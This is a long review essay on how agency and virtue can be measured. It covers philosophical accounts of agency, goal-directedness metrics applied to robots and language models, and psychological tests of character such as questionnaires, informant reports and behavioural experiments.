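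Williams and colleagues propose a less familiar alternative. They begin by rejecting the common view that agency consists of free choices between options. A choice needs a reason. If a reason settles the choice, they argue, the reason produced it and the choice was not free, and if no reason settles it, the choice was random. Saying that people freely choose their reasons doesn't help, because that choice needs reasons too.

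Williams and his colleagues place agency in what comes before deliberation. People continually "take up" some things as their concern and "give themselves over" to others. For example, a nurse who hears a patient call at three in the morning doesn't usually weigh whether to go. She took up the care of her patients long ago, and she renews that commitment by going. Williams and his colleagues accept that such conduct has patterns and that researchers can often predict it, but they think researchers can understand it only from the point of view of the person acting.

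One argument against free choice assumes that a strong enough reason takes away freedom. Compatibilists, who think people could act freely even if earlier events determined everything they do, disagree. Suppose a woman finds a wallet and returns it because it belongs to someone else. That reason settles the matter for her, but a compatibilist would say she acted freely, because she understood the reason and would have acted differently if the wallet had been her own. The psychologists Jack Martin and Jeff Sugarman hold instead that biology and culture shape people's understanding and reasoning but do not fully determine them.

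Other philosophers think that compatibilism concedes too much to determinism. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) describes the view of Helen Steward, who holds that agency is incompatible with determinism and that most animals, if not all, have it. If she is right, a fully determined world contains no agents, and every scale of agency in such a world measures something else. Researchers can start without settling this dispute, because their results are statistical and both sides can accept that people are fairly predictable. Compatibilism does suggest an experiment in which researchers change people's reasons for doing something and see whether they act differently.

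### What scales of self-efficacy capture

The psychologist Albert Bandura put agency at the centre of his theory and used questionnaires to study it. From the 1970s he studied self-efficacy, a person's belief that she can carry out a particular course of action. In his best-known studies, people with a severe fear of snakes rated their confidence that they could perform a series of tasks, ending with letting a snake crawl on their laps. After treatment, their ratings predicted well which tasks they would manage. Other experimenters have raised people's self-efficacy by misleading them about how well they were doing, and found that they kept going longer at a task.

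These findings answer part of the complaint about constructs. A person herself holds an opinion of her own abilities, and changing it can change what she does. Her thoughts therefore help explain her behaviour, which Bandura wanted to show in response to psychologists who explained all behaviour by rewards and punishments.

But a self-efficacy score measures people's confidence that they can do something, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for acting on their own reasons. The brainwashed woman whom Ratchford and colleagues describe could be completely confident that she can carry out her habits, though they are not properly hers. Scales of felt control, which measure how far people think their lives depend on what they do, have a similar limitation. A prisoner who refuses to inform on his friends may report, perhaps correctly, that he has very little control over his life. He would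 score lower than a gambler who thinks he can influence the dice, yet his refusal is a clear case of agency.

Self-efficacy scores are still useful to a doctor who wants to know which patients are likely to give up their exercises. People who think they can't do something often don't try, so self-efficacy affects what they make of their lives. To find out whether people's reasons for acting are their own, a researcher would also have to learn how they came to hold them and whether they would keep them after thinking them over.

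### The intentional stance

AI researchers mostly leave aside whether a system's reasons are its own and ask whether it pursues goals. Many start from the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three ways to predict what a system will do. One can use physics, work out what the system was designed to do, or ask what it would do if it had certain beliefs and desires and acted sensibly on them. He called the third the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess program takes this stance when she assumes that it "wants" to win and looks for its best move. Dennett held that a system whose behaviour can be predicted well in this way really does have beliefs.

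One objection to Dennett's approach is that a thermostat would have beliefs and desires, since we can predict what it does by supposing that it wants the room at 20 degrees. Defenders of the approach reply, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain, that beliefs and desires have to explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. A thermostat fails this test because an engineer who knows how the switch works can predict everything we could predict by supposing this, and also what will happen when the switch sticks.

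A program in a simulated town is a harder case. Park and colleagues built the town in 2023 and gave each program in it a short biography, a record of its experiences and a language model that turned these into plans. One program, whose biography included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, visited the others, invited them and asked what activities they would like. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the goal unifies these many conversations and that they would be hard to explain without it. In this case, researchers can also check the interpretation, because they wrote the goal into the program's files.

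Usually they can't check so easily, and people attribute goals very readily. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, recall a film of simple geometric shapes moving about, which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed to viewers in the 1940s. The viewers described pursuit, fear and escape. So an observer's natural inclination to mention a goal is poor evidence that there is one. A researcher needs to know how much assuming the goal improves her predictions.

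### Measuring the gain in prediction

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turned Dennett's idea into a formula. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, compares two predictions of each choice. One assumes the system chooses at random. The other assumes it pursues a particular goal with a particular degree of competence, and otherwise assumes as little as possible. The score is how much more accurate the second prediction is.

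Suppose a robot comes to the same fork many times and turns left 9 times in 10. A researcher supposes that its goal is to end up on the left, so she gives that outcome a value of +1 and the right a value of −1. The goal-based prediction is then:

P(left) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

The number β represents competence. At β = 0 the robot chooses at random, and as β grows it turns left more and more reliably. The researcher picks the β that best predicts what the robot did, which here is about 1.10 and makes P(left) equal to 0.9. She scores each prediction by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, and averages over the choices:

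Goal: 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325

Chance: ln 0.5 = −0.693

Gain: −0.325 − (−0.693) = 0.368

The gain is about 0.37 nats per choice (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). A sequence of nine choices to the left and one to the right is about 40 times as probable if we assume a goal as it is if we assume random choice.

The researcher could replace the robot with a loaded coin that lands heads 9 times in 10, with heads opening a gate on the left. If she supposes that the coin's goal is to open the left gate, she gets the same result, 0.37 nats. The measure compares the goal only with random choice, not with other explanations, such as the extra weight on one side of the coin.

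MacDermott and colleagues use a more demanding example. A mouse stands between two places, and a piece of cheese is equally likely to be in either. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A coin loaded towards the left would reach the cheese only half the time, however strong its bias, so it would score 0. Moving the target rules out the coin, but not every simple mechanism. A compass needle that always turned towards a magnet would also score 0.69. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would get the same score, because its choices are equally predictable from the cheese's position.

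Nats are a quantity in Michell's sense, since a gain of 0.74 is twice a gain of 0.37. But they measure how much a goal helps someone predict a system's choices, which depends on the situation as well as the system. With four options instead of two, the maximum rises from 0.69 to 1.39, although the system may be no more of an agent. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues made a goal easier by counting more squares on a grid as success. Optimal players' scores on this measure fell, because succeeding at an easy task is weaker evidence that a player was trying.

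The score also depends on which outcomes the researcher examines. If she allows any goal at all, she can always credit a perfectly predictable system with the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and his colleagues note that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would therefore be uninformative. If she leaves out the outcome that the system pursues, the score may be misleadingly low. They suggest reading the score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, and warn that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't show that there is none.

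Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, see a more basic problem in identifying which goal a system has. A mouse in a maze may want a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it may or may not still want the cheese if it could eat it only tomorrow. These are different goals, but several of them may predict the same path through the maze. Adding a second mouse makes the goal harder to identify. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, it may have a poor sense of smell or it may be bluffing, and to tell which, the observer has to model what each mouse expects of the other. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

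Their examples support a weaker conclusion. An experimenter can replace the cheese with bread, feed the mouse beforehand or delay the meal, and each change rules out some of the candidate goals. She will never rule out all of them, but scientists often can't rule out every alternative. However, she can't give a score for goal-directedness in general, without naming a goal and the alternatives she compared it with.

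### Ability and effort in language models

When a language model fails at a task, it may be unable to do it or it may not be using the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these explanations. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they calculate it like this:

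goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

In an invented example, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give towers of 15 centimetres on average, full use of the model's abilities would give 17, and its actual towers average 16.5. Its score is its gain over random choices divided by the gain its abilities allow, which is 1.5 / 2, or 0.75. A clumsy model can score 1 if it makes full use of its abilities.

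The researchers measured those abilities by testing the parts of each task separately. In the tower task, the models could measure a block as often as they liked, but each measurement contained random error, so averaging several would give a better estimate. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking any. The eight models ranked in roughly the same order across four kinds of task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

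Companies have since replaced all these models with much stronger ones, so the rankings are out of date. The method is still useful because it lets researchers test for the difference between ability and effort. However, it assumes that a model makes a full effort on the small tasks, and it measures only how a model pursues the goal in its instructions. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, which conflicts with careful measuring. A low score could therefore mean that a model pursues its goal weakly, or that it pursues two goals at once.

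The best-known measure of what AI systems can do without help, METR's time horizon, isn't designed to make this distinction. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates how long skilled people need for various tasks, most of them in software. A model's 50% time horizon is how long these people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 3.5 minutes. In May 2026 METR put the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons.

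A long time horizon is evidence of ability, which matters a great deal to anyone deciding what work to give a model or assessing what harm it could do. But METR chooses the tasks and the standard of success, so the horizon doesn't show what a model would pursue if nobody gave it a task, or whether it would drop a task for a good reason. A short horizon doesn't show a lack of agency either, since a two-year-old who insists on putting her shoes on herself plainly has aims of her own but would fail all of METR's software tasks.

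### Looking inside the model

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the behaviour of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, and examined its internal workings. They gave the model text maps of grids with walls and asked it to reach a marked square one step at a time. It made more wrong moves when the grids were larger or had more walls. Its performance didn't change significantly when the researchers rotated or reflected a grid, or swapped the start and the goal. This suggests that the model was responding to the layout of the task and not to accidental features of a particular map.

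The researchers then put a key in some of the grids, though there was no door to open. The model still picked up the key in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. In another set of grids, two equally short paths led to the goal and the key lay on one of them. The model collected it 67% of the time. If we treat each attempt as a single choice between two paths, MacDermott and colleagues' formula gives a gain of about 0.06 nats for the assumption that the model was trying to get the key.

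The model may have had a second goal, or it may have learned from descriptions of games that keys are usually worth having, and applied this where it was no use. People do similar things, such as checking their pockets for keys to a house they no longer live in. The behaviour is the same under either explanation, so we can't tell which is right from a score based only on behaviour.

This is why Arghal and colleagues also looked inside the model. They trained probes, small programs that read particular information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. Such a map can help explain mistakes. If it puts the goal in the wrong place, a move in the wrong direction may be a sensible attempt to reach the goal.

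A probe can show that a model contains some information, but researchers have to alter that information and watch for changes in behaviour before they can conclude that the model uses it. Rajcic and Søgaard add that probes also face the problem of describing goals precisely, since someone has to decide whether a pattern of activity represents "reach the square" or "reach the square quickly".

### Does agency depend on the observer's frame?

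Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every measurement of agency depends on a "reference frame", their term for choices the observer makes beforehand. They start from a definition common in biology and philosophy, under which an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to that goal. They argue that a system meets or fails each of these conditions only relative to a reference frame.

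The observer's role is easiest to see with boundaries. When a person feels her way with a stick, an observer could count the stick as part of her or as part of the world. The source of an action also depends on which causes the observer includes in the model. Goals are too easy to find, since even a broken thermostat that always heats the room to 20 degrees behaves as if that were its goal, and a rock behaves as if rolling downhill were its goal. Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change. A program that always gives the same answer to the same question is adaptive if adapting only means giving different answers to different questions, but not if it means changing those answers with experience.

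Abel and his colleagues offer this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work. They argue persuasively that an observer has to make these choices, but their claim that the choices are arbitrary is stronger. Some frames predict better than others. Treating the person and her stick as one system helps explain how she notices the kerb, whereas treating her and a passing bus as one system explains nothing. Abel and his colleagues themselves mention predictive and explanatory power as a possible way to choose between frames.

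A property can depend on a frame of reference and still be measurable. A passenger walking along a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the track. Physicists can measure both, and can calculate one from the other if they know the train's speed. But nobody has a rule for converting a measurement of agency from one frame to another. This already causes difficulties with AI systems. A developer who counts a model's stored notes as part of the system may find that the system works towards the same goal for weeks. One who counts only the model may find that it starts afresh in every conversation and takes its goal from whatever notes she gives it.

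## What do tests of virtue capture, and what do they leave out?

Acting for reasons of one's own is only part of virtue, which also takes perception, feeling, judgment, action and stability. Psychologists have tests for each of these parts, but a test of one usually misses others.

The Hedgehog Review's *Measuring Virtue in the Audit Society* describes a conference at Oriel College, Oxford, where many speakers were confident that scientists can measure virtue but agreed very little on how. Some of this disagreement is harmless, since testing one person's courage and evaluating a school's lessons in courage require different methods. The rest matters more, because a researcher who leaves out motives or judgment may be measuring something other than virtue.

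### Asking people about themselves

The best-known questionnaire about virtue is the Values in Action Inventory of Strengths, or VIA, based on a classification that Christopher Peterson and Martin Seligman published in 2004. It covers 24 character strengths under six headings: wisdom, courage, humanity, justice, temperance and transcendence. Peterson and Seligman chose strengths partly because many cultures and periods have valued them. Researchers who later analysed several large sets of answers found three groups of strengths, which they called caring, inquisitiveness and self-control. The six headings could still be right, because kindness and fairness might be different virtues even if they nearly always occur in the same people.

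A more serious problem is that people taking the VIA mostly report what they usually do. Their answers cover how they act and, to some extent, how consistently, but not why. A man who buys expensive presents to show how rich he is can truthfully agree that he gives generously.

Questionnaires can cover more than behaviour. In 2017 Morgan and others published a measure of gratitude with separate questions about grateful acts, feelings and attitudes, and about what people count as gratitude. People who scored high on more of these components also reported greater well-being. But someone who tends to describe everything about herself favourably would score high on both gratitude and well-being. The measure has no questions about excessive gratitude, so it cannot identify an employee who is so grateful for his job that he thanks his boss for paying him late.

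People who want to look good may exaggerate their virtues, and some exaggerate much more than others. Comparisons between people can therefore mislead even if everyone exaggerates in the same direction. Some researchers argue that a shared direction is enough to keep comparisons useful, and they point to weak correlations between virtue questionnaires and tests of the wish to look good.

### Asking people who know them

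Friends and relatives can report what they have seen. In *Agreement on the perception of moral character*, Helzer, Furr and colleagues collected self-ratings from 173 people on 41 statements about honesty, fairness, compassion, temperance and morality in general. They also collected ratings of the same people from 493 informants, who were friends, relatives and colleagues. Informants agreed with one another and with the people they rated, both about character in general and about particular traits. If Ana's mother and a colleague who has never met her mother both rate Ana as unusually honest, their agreement most likely reflects something about Ana.

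The mother and the colleague might also agree because both are fond of her. To check for this, Helzer and colleagues asked informants how much they liked the person. Participants nominated their own informants, and 90 of the original 263 participants were missing from the final data because they lacked enough usable responses. People with few friends willing to describe them may therefore have been underrepresented, and this bias is harder to check.

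Informants also have trouble telling why people act as they do. Colleagues may know that a manager divides bonuses fairly without knowing whether she does it because she cares about fairness or because she wants to avoid complaints. Earlier researchers found much less agreement about people's sincerity than about their fairness or modesty. Informant reports are therefore better evidence of stable conduct than of good motives.

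### Testing judgment

Moral dilemmas test how people reason. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg asked whether a man should steal a drug for his dying wife if he cannot afford it. He scored people on their reasons, whichever answer they chose. Tests of medical ethics also tend to examine how well doctors reason about ethical principles and explain them.

Someone who takes such a test doesn't have to notice the moral problem, because the question has already pointed it out. An accountant may write an excellent answer about conflicts of interest without realising that he has one himself. He may also know exactly what he ought to do and not do it.

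Tests that use dilemmas favour people who can explain themselves, and philosophers disagree about whether virtue requires this. In *A Philosophically Informed Virtue Science*, a chapter of their 2024 book, the psychologist Blaine Fowers, the philosopher Bradford Cokelet and the psychologist Nathan Leonhardt side with those who think that at least the higher forms of many virtues involve deliberation and articulate knowledge. They acknowledge that others, such as Michael Slote, think virtue is mainly a matter of mature empathy. A nurse who always knows which patient needs company, but can't say how she knows, would do badly on a test of dilemmas. If Slote is right, her low score is weak evidence about her virtue.

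In 2022 Darnell and others tried to measure practical wisdom more fully by dividing it into four functions. A manager who discovers that a friend on her team has exaggerated his sales, for example, would need all four. She has to see that this is a moral matter, have some idea of what a good life involves and how her response could contribute to it, weigh loyalty against honesty, and keep her anger in proportion. The researchers used parts of existing tests, including self-ratings, multiple-choice questions and questions about imagined situations that called for short written answers. The answers fitted the four-function model, and people with higher scores behaved more prosocially.

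The researchers presented this as a proof of concept and said their questions only approximated practical wisdom. Written situations also make part of the task too easy. In real life, the manager would have to decide whether to look at the sales figures more closely, whom to ask and when to stop asking. A test that gives her all the relevant facts doesn't show whether she would have looked for them.

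### Giving people a chance to behave badly

Researchers can watch what people do instead of relying on what they say. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal. In one test, they secretly recorded the children's answers, then handed the papers back with the correct answers so that the children could mark their own work. Hartshorne and May could then see who had changed an answer. Other tests gave children a chance to cheat at games or keep coins that weren't theirs.

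Children who cheated in one setting were somewhat more likely to cheat in another. The average correlation usually quoted from the study is about 0.23, so a child's result on one test accounts for only about 5% (0.23 squared) of the differences between children on another. Helzer and colleagues recount that such results led psychologists to turn from moral character to the situations that make people in general behave better or worse.

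A behavioural test doesn't show why a child behaved honestly. She may leave her answers alone because changing them would be dishonest, or because she suspects a trap. But Hartshorne and May tested the same children in several settings, so their results are direct evidence about whether honesty is a stable trait.

### The situationist argument

From the late 1990s, the philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris used research of this kind to challenge theories of ethics based on Aristotle's account of virtue. Their position, called situationism, is that most people lack "global" traits, which would appear reliably across very different situations. A person with global honesty would be honest in exams, in business and in marriage. Doris summed up his view as "people typically lack character". Both philosophers accepted that people can have "local" traits, such as honesty in exams, and that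 a few people may be fully virtuous.

They concentrated on compassion because psychologists had done many experiments on helping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) describes three that were central to their case. In one, from 1972, Isen and Levin arranged for some people to find a dime in the coin return of a public telephone, while others found nothing. Each person then had a chance to help someone who had dropped some papers. Of those who found a dime, 88% helped, compared with 4% of those who did not. Later researchers had trouble repeating this result, although many other studies have found that mood affects helping.

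In a 1969 experiment by Latané and Rodin, people heard a crash in the next room and then a woman screaming, as if a bookcase had fallen on her. Of those who were alone, 70% tried to help, compared with only 7% of those sitting with a stranger who did nothing.

The third experiment was one of Stanley Milgram's obedience studies. He told participants to give someone in another room a stronger electric shock for each wrong answer. The shocks were not real, but participants thought they were. At 270 volts the person screamed in agony and demanded to be let out, yet 80% of participants went at least that far. Under pressure from the experimenter, 65% continued to 450 volts.

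Many people in these experiments helped, but Harman and Doris were troubled by how easily irrelevant things affected whether they did. A woman trapped under a bookcase needs help just as badly when a stranger in the next room does nothing. A compassionate person should respond to her need, but most participants seemed to respond to something else.

These experiments are good evidence that many people's helping depends on things that shouldn't matter. They are weaker evidence about whether some people are consistently more compassionate than others, because each experiment compared different people in different conditions. Suppose the people in Latané and Rodin's experiment could be ranked by compassion, and the ranking stayed the same in every situation. A passive stranger might make helping harder for all of them, so that only the most compassionate 7% still helped. The results would be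 the same if people's compassion varied haphazardly from one situation to the next. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to observe the same people in different situations, as Hartshorne and May did.

Laboratory emergencies may also be misleading. In 2019 Philpot and colleagues studied 219 security-camera recordings of public aggression in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of them, but on average about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than 4 intervened. This doesn't show that the others lacked compassion, since a fifth person may be no use once four are separating a fight.

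Some philosophers suggest that participants had compassion but that another virtue outweighed it, such as trust in Milgram's experimenter. The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver gave the less flattering explanation that people were confused and afraid of embarrassing themselves. This fits the results with the passive stranger well. It also explains the participants' behavior by what they thought and felt, instead of treating the situation as a force that acted on them directly. But if Sabini and Silver are right, most participants still fell short of compassion, because compassion should outweigh the fear of looking foolish when someone is screaming for help.

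Most defenders of Aristotle are untroubled by this, because Plato and Aristotle themselves thought virtue was rare. This reply protects their theory, since a standard can be correct even if few people meet it. But if hardly anyone is compassionate in Aristotle's sense, ranking ordinary people with a compassion questionnaire mostly compares people who lack the virtue.

### Averages, distributions and mixed traits

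Psychologists who defend traits reply that a single act is as unreliable as a single question in an exam. A formula published by Charles Spearman and William Brown in 1910 shows how much averaging helps. If tests have an average correlation of r with one another, the expected correlation between one average of k tests and another average of k similar tests is:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If single tests correlate at 0.23, as Hartshorne and May found, two averages of ten tests each should correlate at 2.3 / 3.07, or about 0.75, and two averages of thirty at 0.90. A teacher could therefore learn a lot from repeated tests about which pupils cheat most over a year, even though one test would hardly help her predict whether a particular boy will copy on Friday.

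Averaging shows that people can differ in stable ways even when the correlations between single acts are low, which answers the claim that such differences don't exist. But averaging preserves any stable influence on behavior, so it doesn't address the complaint that people help for the wrong reasons. For example, a boy who never cheats because he is always afraid of getting caught would still have a high average.

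The psychologist William Fleeson records how a person expresses a trait from moment to moment and treats the resulting distribution as part of the trait, which preserves the variation that an average hides. *Against Reductivist Character Realism* illustrates this with two women, Emma and Ingrid. Over two weeks, Emma's generosity fluctuates between medium and very high, while Ingrid's distribution is centred between medium and low. Emma is clearly the more generous of the two, although the behaviour of both women varies.

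Fleeson and Eranda Jayawickreme developed this into Whole Trait Theory, which attributes the distribution to causes including people's goals and how they interpret their situation. In a study of ordinary personality by McCabe and Fleeson, people's goals at a given moment predicted 50–75% of the variation in their behavior. If something similar holds for helping, the passive stranger may affect whether people help by changing their goals. Someone who would otherwise try to rescue the woman may instead try not to look foolish.

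The philosopher Christian Miller agrees with Harman and Doris that most people lack the traditional virtues, but he thinks people do have stable characters. As *In Defense of Ordinary Moral Character Judgment* explains, his theory of mixed traits holds that full virtues and vices exist but are rare. Most people instead have a lasting set of beliefs and desires about helping, some admirable and some not. A good mood or empathy makes them more likely to help, and fear of embarrassment makes them less likely. The same person might help after finding a dime but stay in her seat beside the passive stranger, without any change in her character.

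Miller's theory fits the experiments better than the view that everyone is compassionate or the view that people have no character. But it could become too hard to disprove, because a researcher can explain almost any failure to help by adding another inhibition afterwards. To test the theory, she would have to identify a person's inhibitions first and then predict what he will do in a new situation. A report that he helps readily when he is alone and rarely when he might look foolish would be more useful than a compassion score of 3.4.

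### Why the biggest giver may not be the most generous

Aristotle thought that each virtue lies between two vices, as courage lies between cowardice and recklessness. On his account, a generous person gives the right amount to the right people at the right time, so someone who habitually gives too much is not generous. Yet psychologists have reported that people can have too much of a virtue, citing findings such as links between forgiveness and continued abuse in relationships, and between generosity and problems at work. It is hard to see how anyone could have too much of a virtue if a virtue is by definition the right response.

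Vincent Ng and Louis Tay trace this paradox to the way psychologists measure virtue. In *Lost in Translation* (2020), they argue that virtue consists in doing what is best in each situation, while most questionnaires measure a general tendency to behave in a certain way. Suppose a colleague's leaving party calls for a gift of 2, in tens of pounds, and a friend's emergency calls for 8:

| | Party (2 is right) | Emergency (8 is right) | Total | Average miss |
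|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 6 | 6 | 12 | 3 |
| Carl | 5 | 5 | 10 | 3 |
| Ana | 2 | 8 | 10 | 0 |

Ben has the highest total, although he gave too much at the party and too little in the emergency. Ana gave the right amount both times, but her total is the same as Carl's. A researcher with only the totals would rank Ben as the most generous and couldn't tell Ana from Carl.

A researcher might measure generosity by how much each person gives in total. If gifts do the most good when they suit the occasion, results will improve as totals rise from very low levels, then get worse as more people give more than the occasion calls for. The researcher may conclude that too much generosity is harmful. But in Aristotle's sense, the people with the highest totals have too little generosity, because they don't judge well what to give.

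Ordinary checks of reliability can make this worse. Ben gives the same amount both times, so he looks perfectly consistent. The Association for Psychological Science's *New Content From Perspectives on Psychological Science* summarises Ng and Tay's point that trait measures treat variation between situations as error. In Ana's case, that variation is the evidence of her virtue. Researchers using Fleeson's distributions would face the same problem if they compared only the centres, since Ben's is 6 and Ana's is 5. They would also need to record what each situation called for, as well as what each person did.

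Ng and Tay conclude that researchers cannot properly measure virtues as general tendencies in behaviour. Their conclusion seems right for totals and averages of behaviour, but it doesn't rule out every score. The last column of the table is a score, and it puts Ana first. But to calculate it, someone had to decide that 2 and 8 were the right gifts. The right gift also depends on the giver, since 8 may be trivial for a surgeon but a month's food for a student. And a low average miss doesn't show a good motive, because Ana might have chosen both gifts to impress her boss.

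Researchers can try to avoid deciding what is right by leaving that judgment to the respondent, for example by asking whether people agree with the statement "I give what the situation calls for". But Ben presumably thought 6 was right both times, so he would agree as readily as Ana.

### The STRIVE-4 programme

Fowers and three co-authors set out an ambitious plan for research on virtue in *The Emerging Science of Virtue* (2021). In their model, STRIVE-4, virtues are scalar traits (people have them to different degrees) that people express differently in different roles and situations. The model also connects virtues to values that help make up a flourishing life. The "4" refers to four components: knowledge, behaviour, emotion or motivation, and disposition. In *Virtue Theory* (2024), Fowers, Cokelet and Leonhardt replaced disposition with practical wisdom.

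The 2021 article derives 26 hypotheses from the model, so researchers can find out which parts of it are wrong. One is that a virtuous person's behaviour should change with her role. When judging a competition, she should be fair to all the competitors, even though loyalty to a friend would be appropriate elsewhere.

Fowers and colleagues study the ordinary virtues that people ascribe to their neighbours and leave ideal virtue to philosophers. They expect a kind person to be kind with some consistency but allow for tiredness, distraction and mistakes. This is a reasonable answer to situationists who demand near-perfect consistency. The worry about motives remains, because people who call a neighbour kind usually assume that he cares about others.

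Julia Driver would not make that assumption. She thinks a trait is a virtue if it generally has good effects, whatever the person feels. She imagines creatures whose children live much longer if their parents beat them severely at a certain age. The parents can bring themselves to do this only by coming to enjoy it, and Driver would count their desire to do it as a virtue. A researcher who agreed with her could ignore motives and study consequences. *A Philosophically Informed Virtue Science* sets her view aside for empirical work because ordinary people think virtue requires good motives. A researcher who wants to measure what people mean by "kind" therefore has to look for such motives.

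*Virtues as Scalar Traits* (Fowers, Cokelet and Leonhardt, 2024) summarizes evidence from reliable questionnaires on courage, gratitude and compassion. People who score higher on them tend to have greater well-being, and neither standard personality traits nor the wish to look good fully accounts for the scores. The paper also reports that the scores are supported by reports from people who know the respondents, and that studies in which people report repeatedly find both consistency within people and differences between them. In a separate 2022 study, Fowers and others found that people who scored high on a fairness questionnaire were less affected by features of a situation that can lead people to act unfairly. That study comes closest to answering Harman and Doris, because it tests whether people with more of a virtue better resist irrelevant influences.

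Together, these findings make it likely that people differ in lasting ways related to virtue. They support ranking people more than measuring amounts of virtue, because a questionnaire could be reliable and predict well-being even if people could be ranked by courage but courage did not come in amounts. Michell suspects that many psychological attributes are like this.

Fowers and colleagues also describe a virtue as a way of acting, in which someone's thoughts, feelings and behaviour respond intelligently to what is happening, rather than as a force inside a person that produces behaviour. This fits Aristotle's view, but it makes it less clear what a questionnaire measures. On Borsboom's causal account, a test is valid only if differences in the attribute produce differences in the score. If courage is a way of acting, sampling how people act is a more natural method than a questionnaire.

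### Sampling daily life

Most research on virtue has used questionnaires that people fill in once. Fowers and colleagues object that these cannot show whether a person is consistent over time. Wagner and Gander, in *Character strength traits, states, and emotional well-being*, similarly criticize earlier research on character strengths for neglecting variation within a person, which they studied using a daily diary.

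In *Virtues as Properly Motivated, Self-Integrated Traits*, Fowers, Cokelet and Laurenceau planned a more detailed study of fairness and kindness. Participants would report on their activities four times a day for 14 days. They would describe the situation, their behaviour, their goals and how motivated they felt, and say whether the behaviour fitted their idea of themselves. The researchers would then interview some participants about virtue in their lives.

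This design covers more of a virtue than the other instruments because it records motives close to the time of the act and can show whether someone is kind only to people he likes. Snow, Warren and Wright (2020), in *Virtue Measurement*, provide a theory that suits this design. The theory combines Whole Trait Theory with a broadly Aristotelian account of virtue, and so connects the distribution of a person's behaviour to whether that behaviour was virtuous.

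Repeated self-reports are weakest at measuring perception. A man who doesn't notice that a colleague is close to tears can't report it, so his diary may make it seem that he had no occasions for kindness that day. A more perceptive man might record three such occasions and admit that he ignored one, which would make his diary look worse. To correct for this, researchers would need another source of information, such as the colleague's diary.

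### Separate scores for the parts of a virtue

*Virtue in Measurement* (McManus, 2025) includes a proposal that McManus and his supervisors first published in 2024. They suggest a separate set of questions for each part of a virtue: behaviour, emotion, practical wisdom and motives, which include concern for others, concern for oneself and an appreciation of excellence. Another set would measure the vice of excess. A person would count as high in a virtue only if she scored high on the parts of the virtue but not on excess.

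McManus tried this with conscientiousness, using three samples totalling 1,478 people from New Zealand and the United States. An eight-factor model fitted the answers best. People who scored higher on virtuous conscientiousness reported more satisfaction with life, while those who scored higher on excess reported more stress, anxiety and depression. We would expect the second result from Aristotle's account, but it could also occur because anxious people judge themselves harshly and say that they overdo things.

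The separate scores are an improvement on a total. They distinguish between two women who work equally carefully, one because her patients depend on her and the other only for her reputation. They also address part of Ng and Tay's objection, since someone who knows he gives too much will score high on excess. Ben doesn't know he gives too much, so he may still score low on excess and high on practical wisdom. The 2024 proposal acknowledges this problem and suggests adding questions that test practical wisdom instead of asking people to rate their own.

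McManus also used a Rasch model to convert the scores to an interval scale. Michell's criticism of other uses of the model applies here too, because a good fit doesn't show that conscientiousness comes in equal units.

### What a school could measure

Randall Curren and Ben Kotzee ask what purpose measuring virtue would serve. In *Can virtue be measured?* (2014), they reject a common conception of measurement in psychology on which a trait is nothing more than the behaviour a test records. They are realists, meaning they think virtue exists whether or not anyone tests for it, and that a test can therefore be wrong about it. They also don't equate virtue with a set of behaviours, which makes their view non-reductive.

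This explains why a test could record everything Ben gave and still miss whether he was generous, but it doesn't tell researchers how to detect what the test missed. *Against Reductivist Character Realism* describes how a related disagreement affects test design. A researcher who thinks gratitude is only a collection of small dispositions can start by gathering examples of them. One who thinks gratitude explains those dispositions has to define it first and then work out how it would show itself in different roles and situations. The second approach is harder, but the first researcher also needs some idea of gratitude to decide which examples to include.

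Curren and Kotzee think schools could measure virtue well enough to evaluate a programme of character education, without working out how virtuous each pupil is. They oppose high-stakes tests of virtue, which they expect to be counterproductive. Suppose a school has 90 pupils. It could choose 30 at random for a test of what they notice, ask another 30 about their motives in situations they have faced, and observe how the remaining 30 behave. After a year it could repeat this to see whether the group had improved in each respect, without giving any pupil an overall score.

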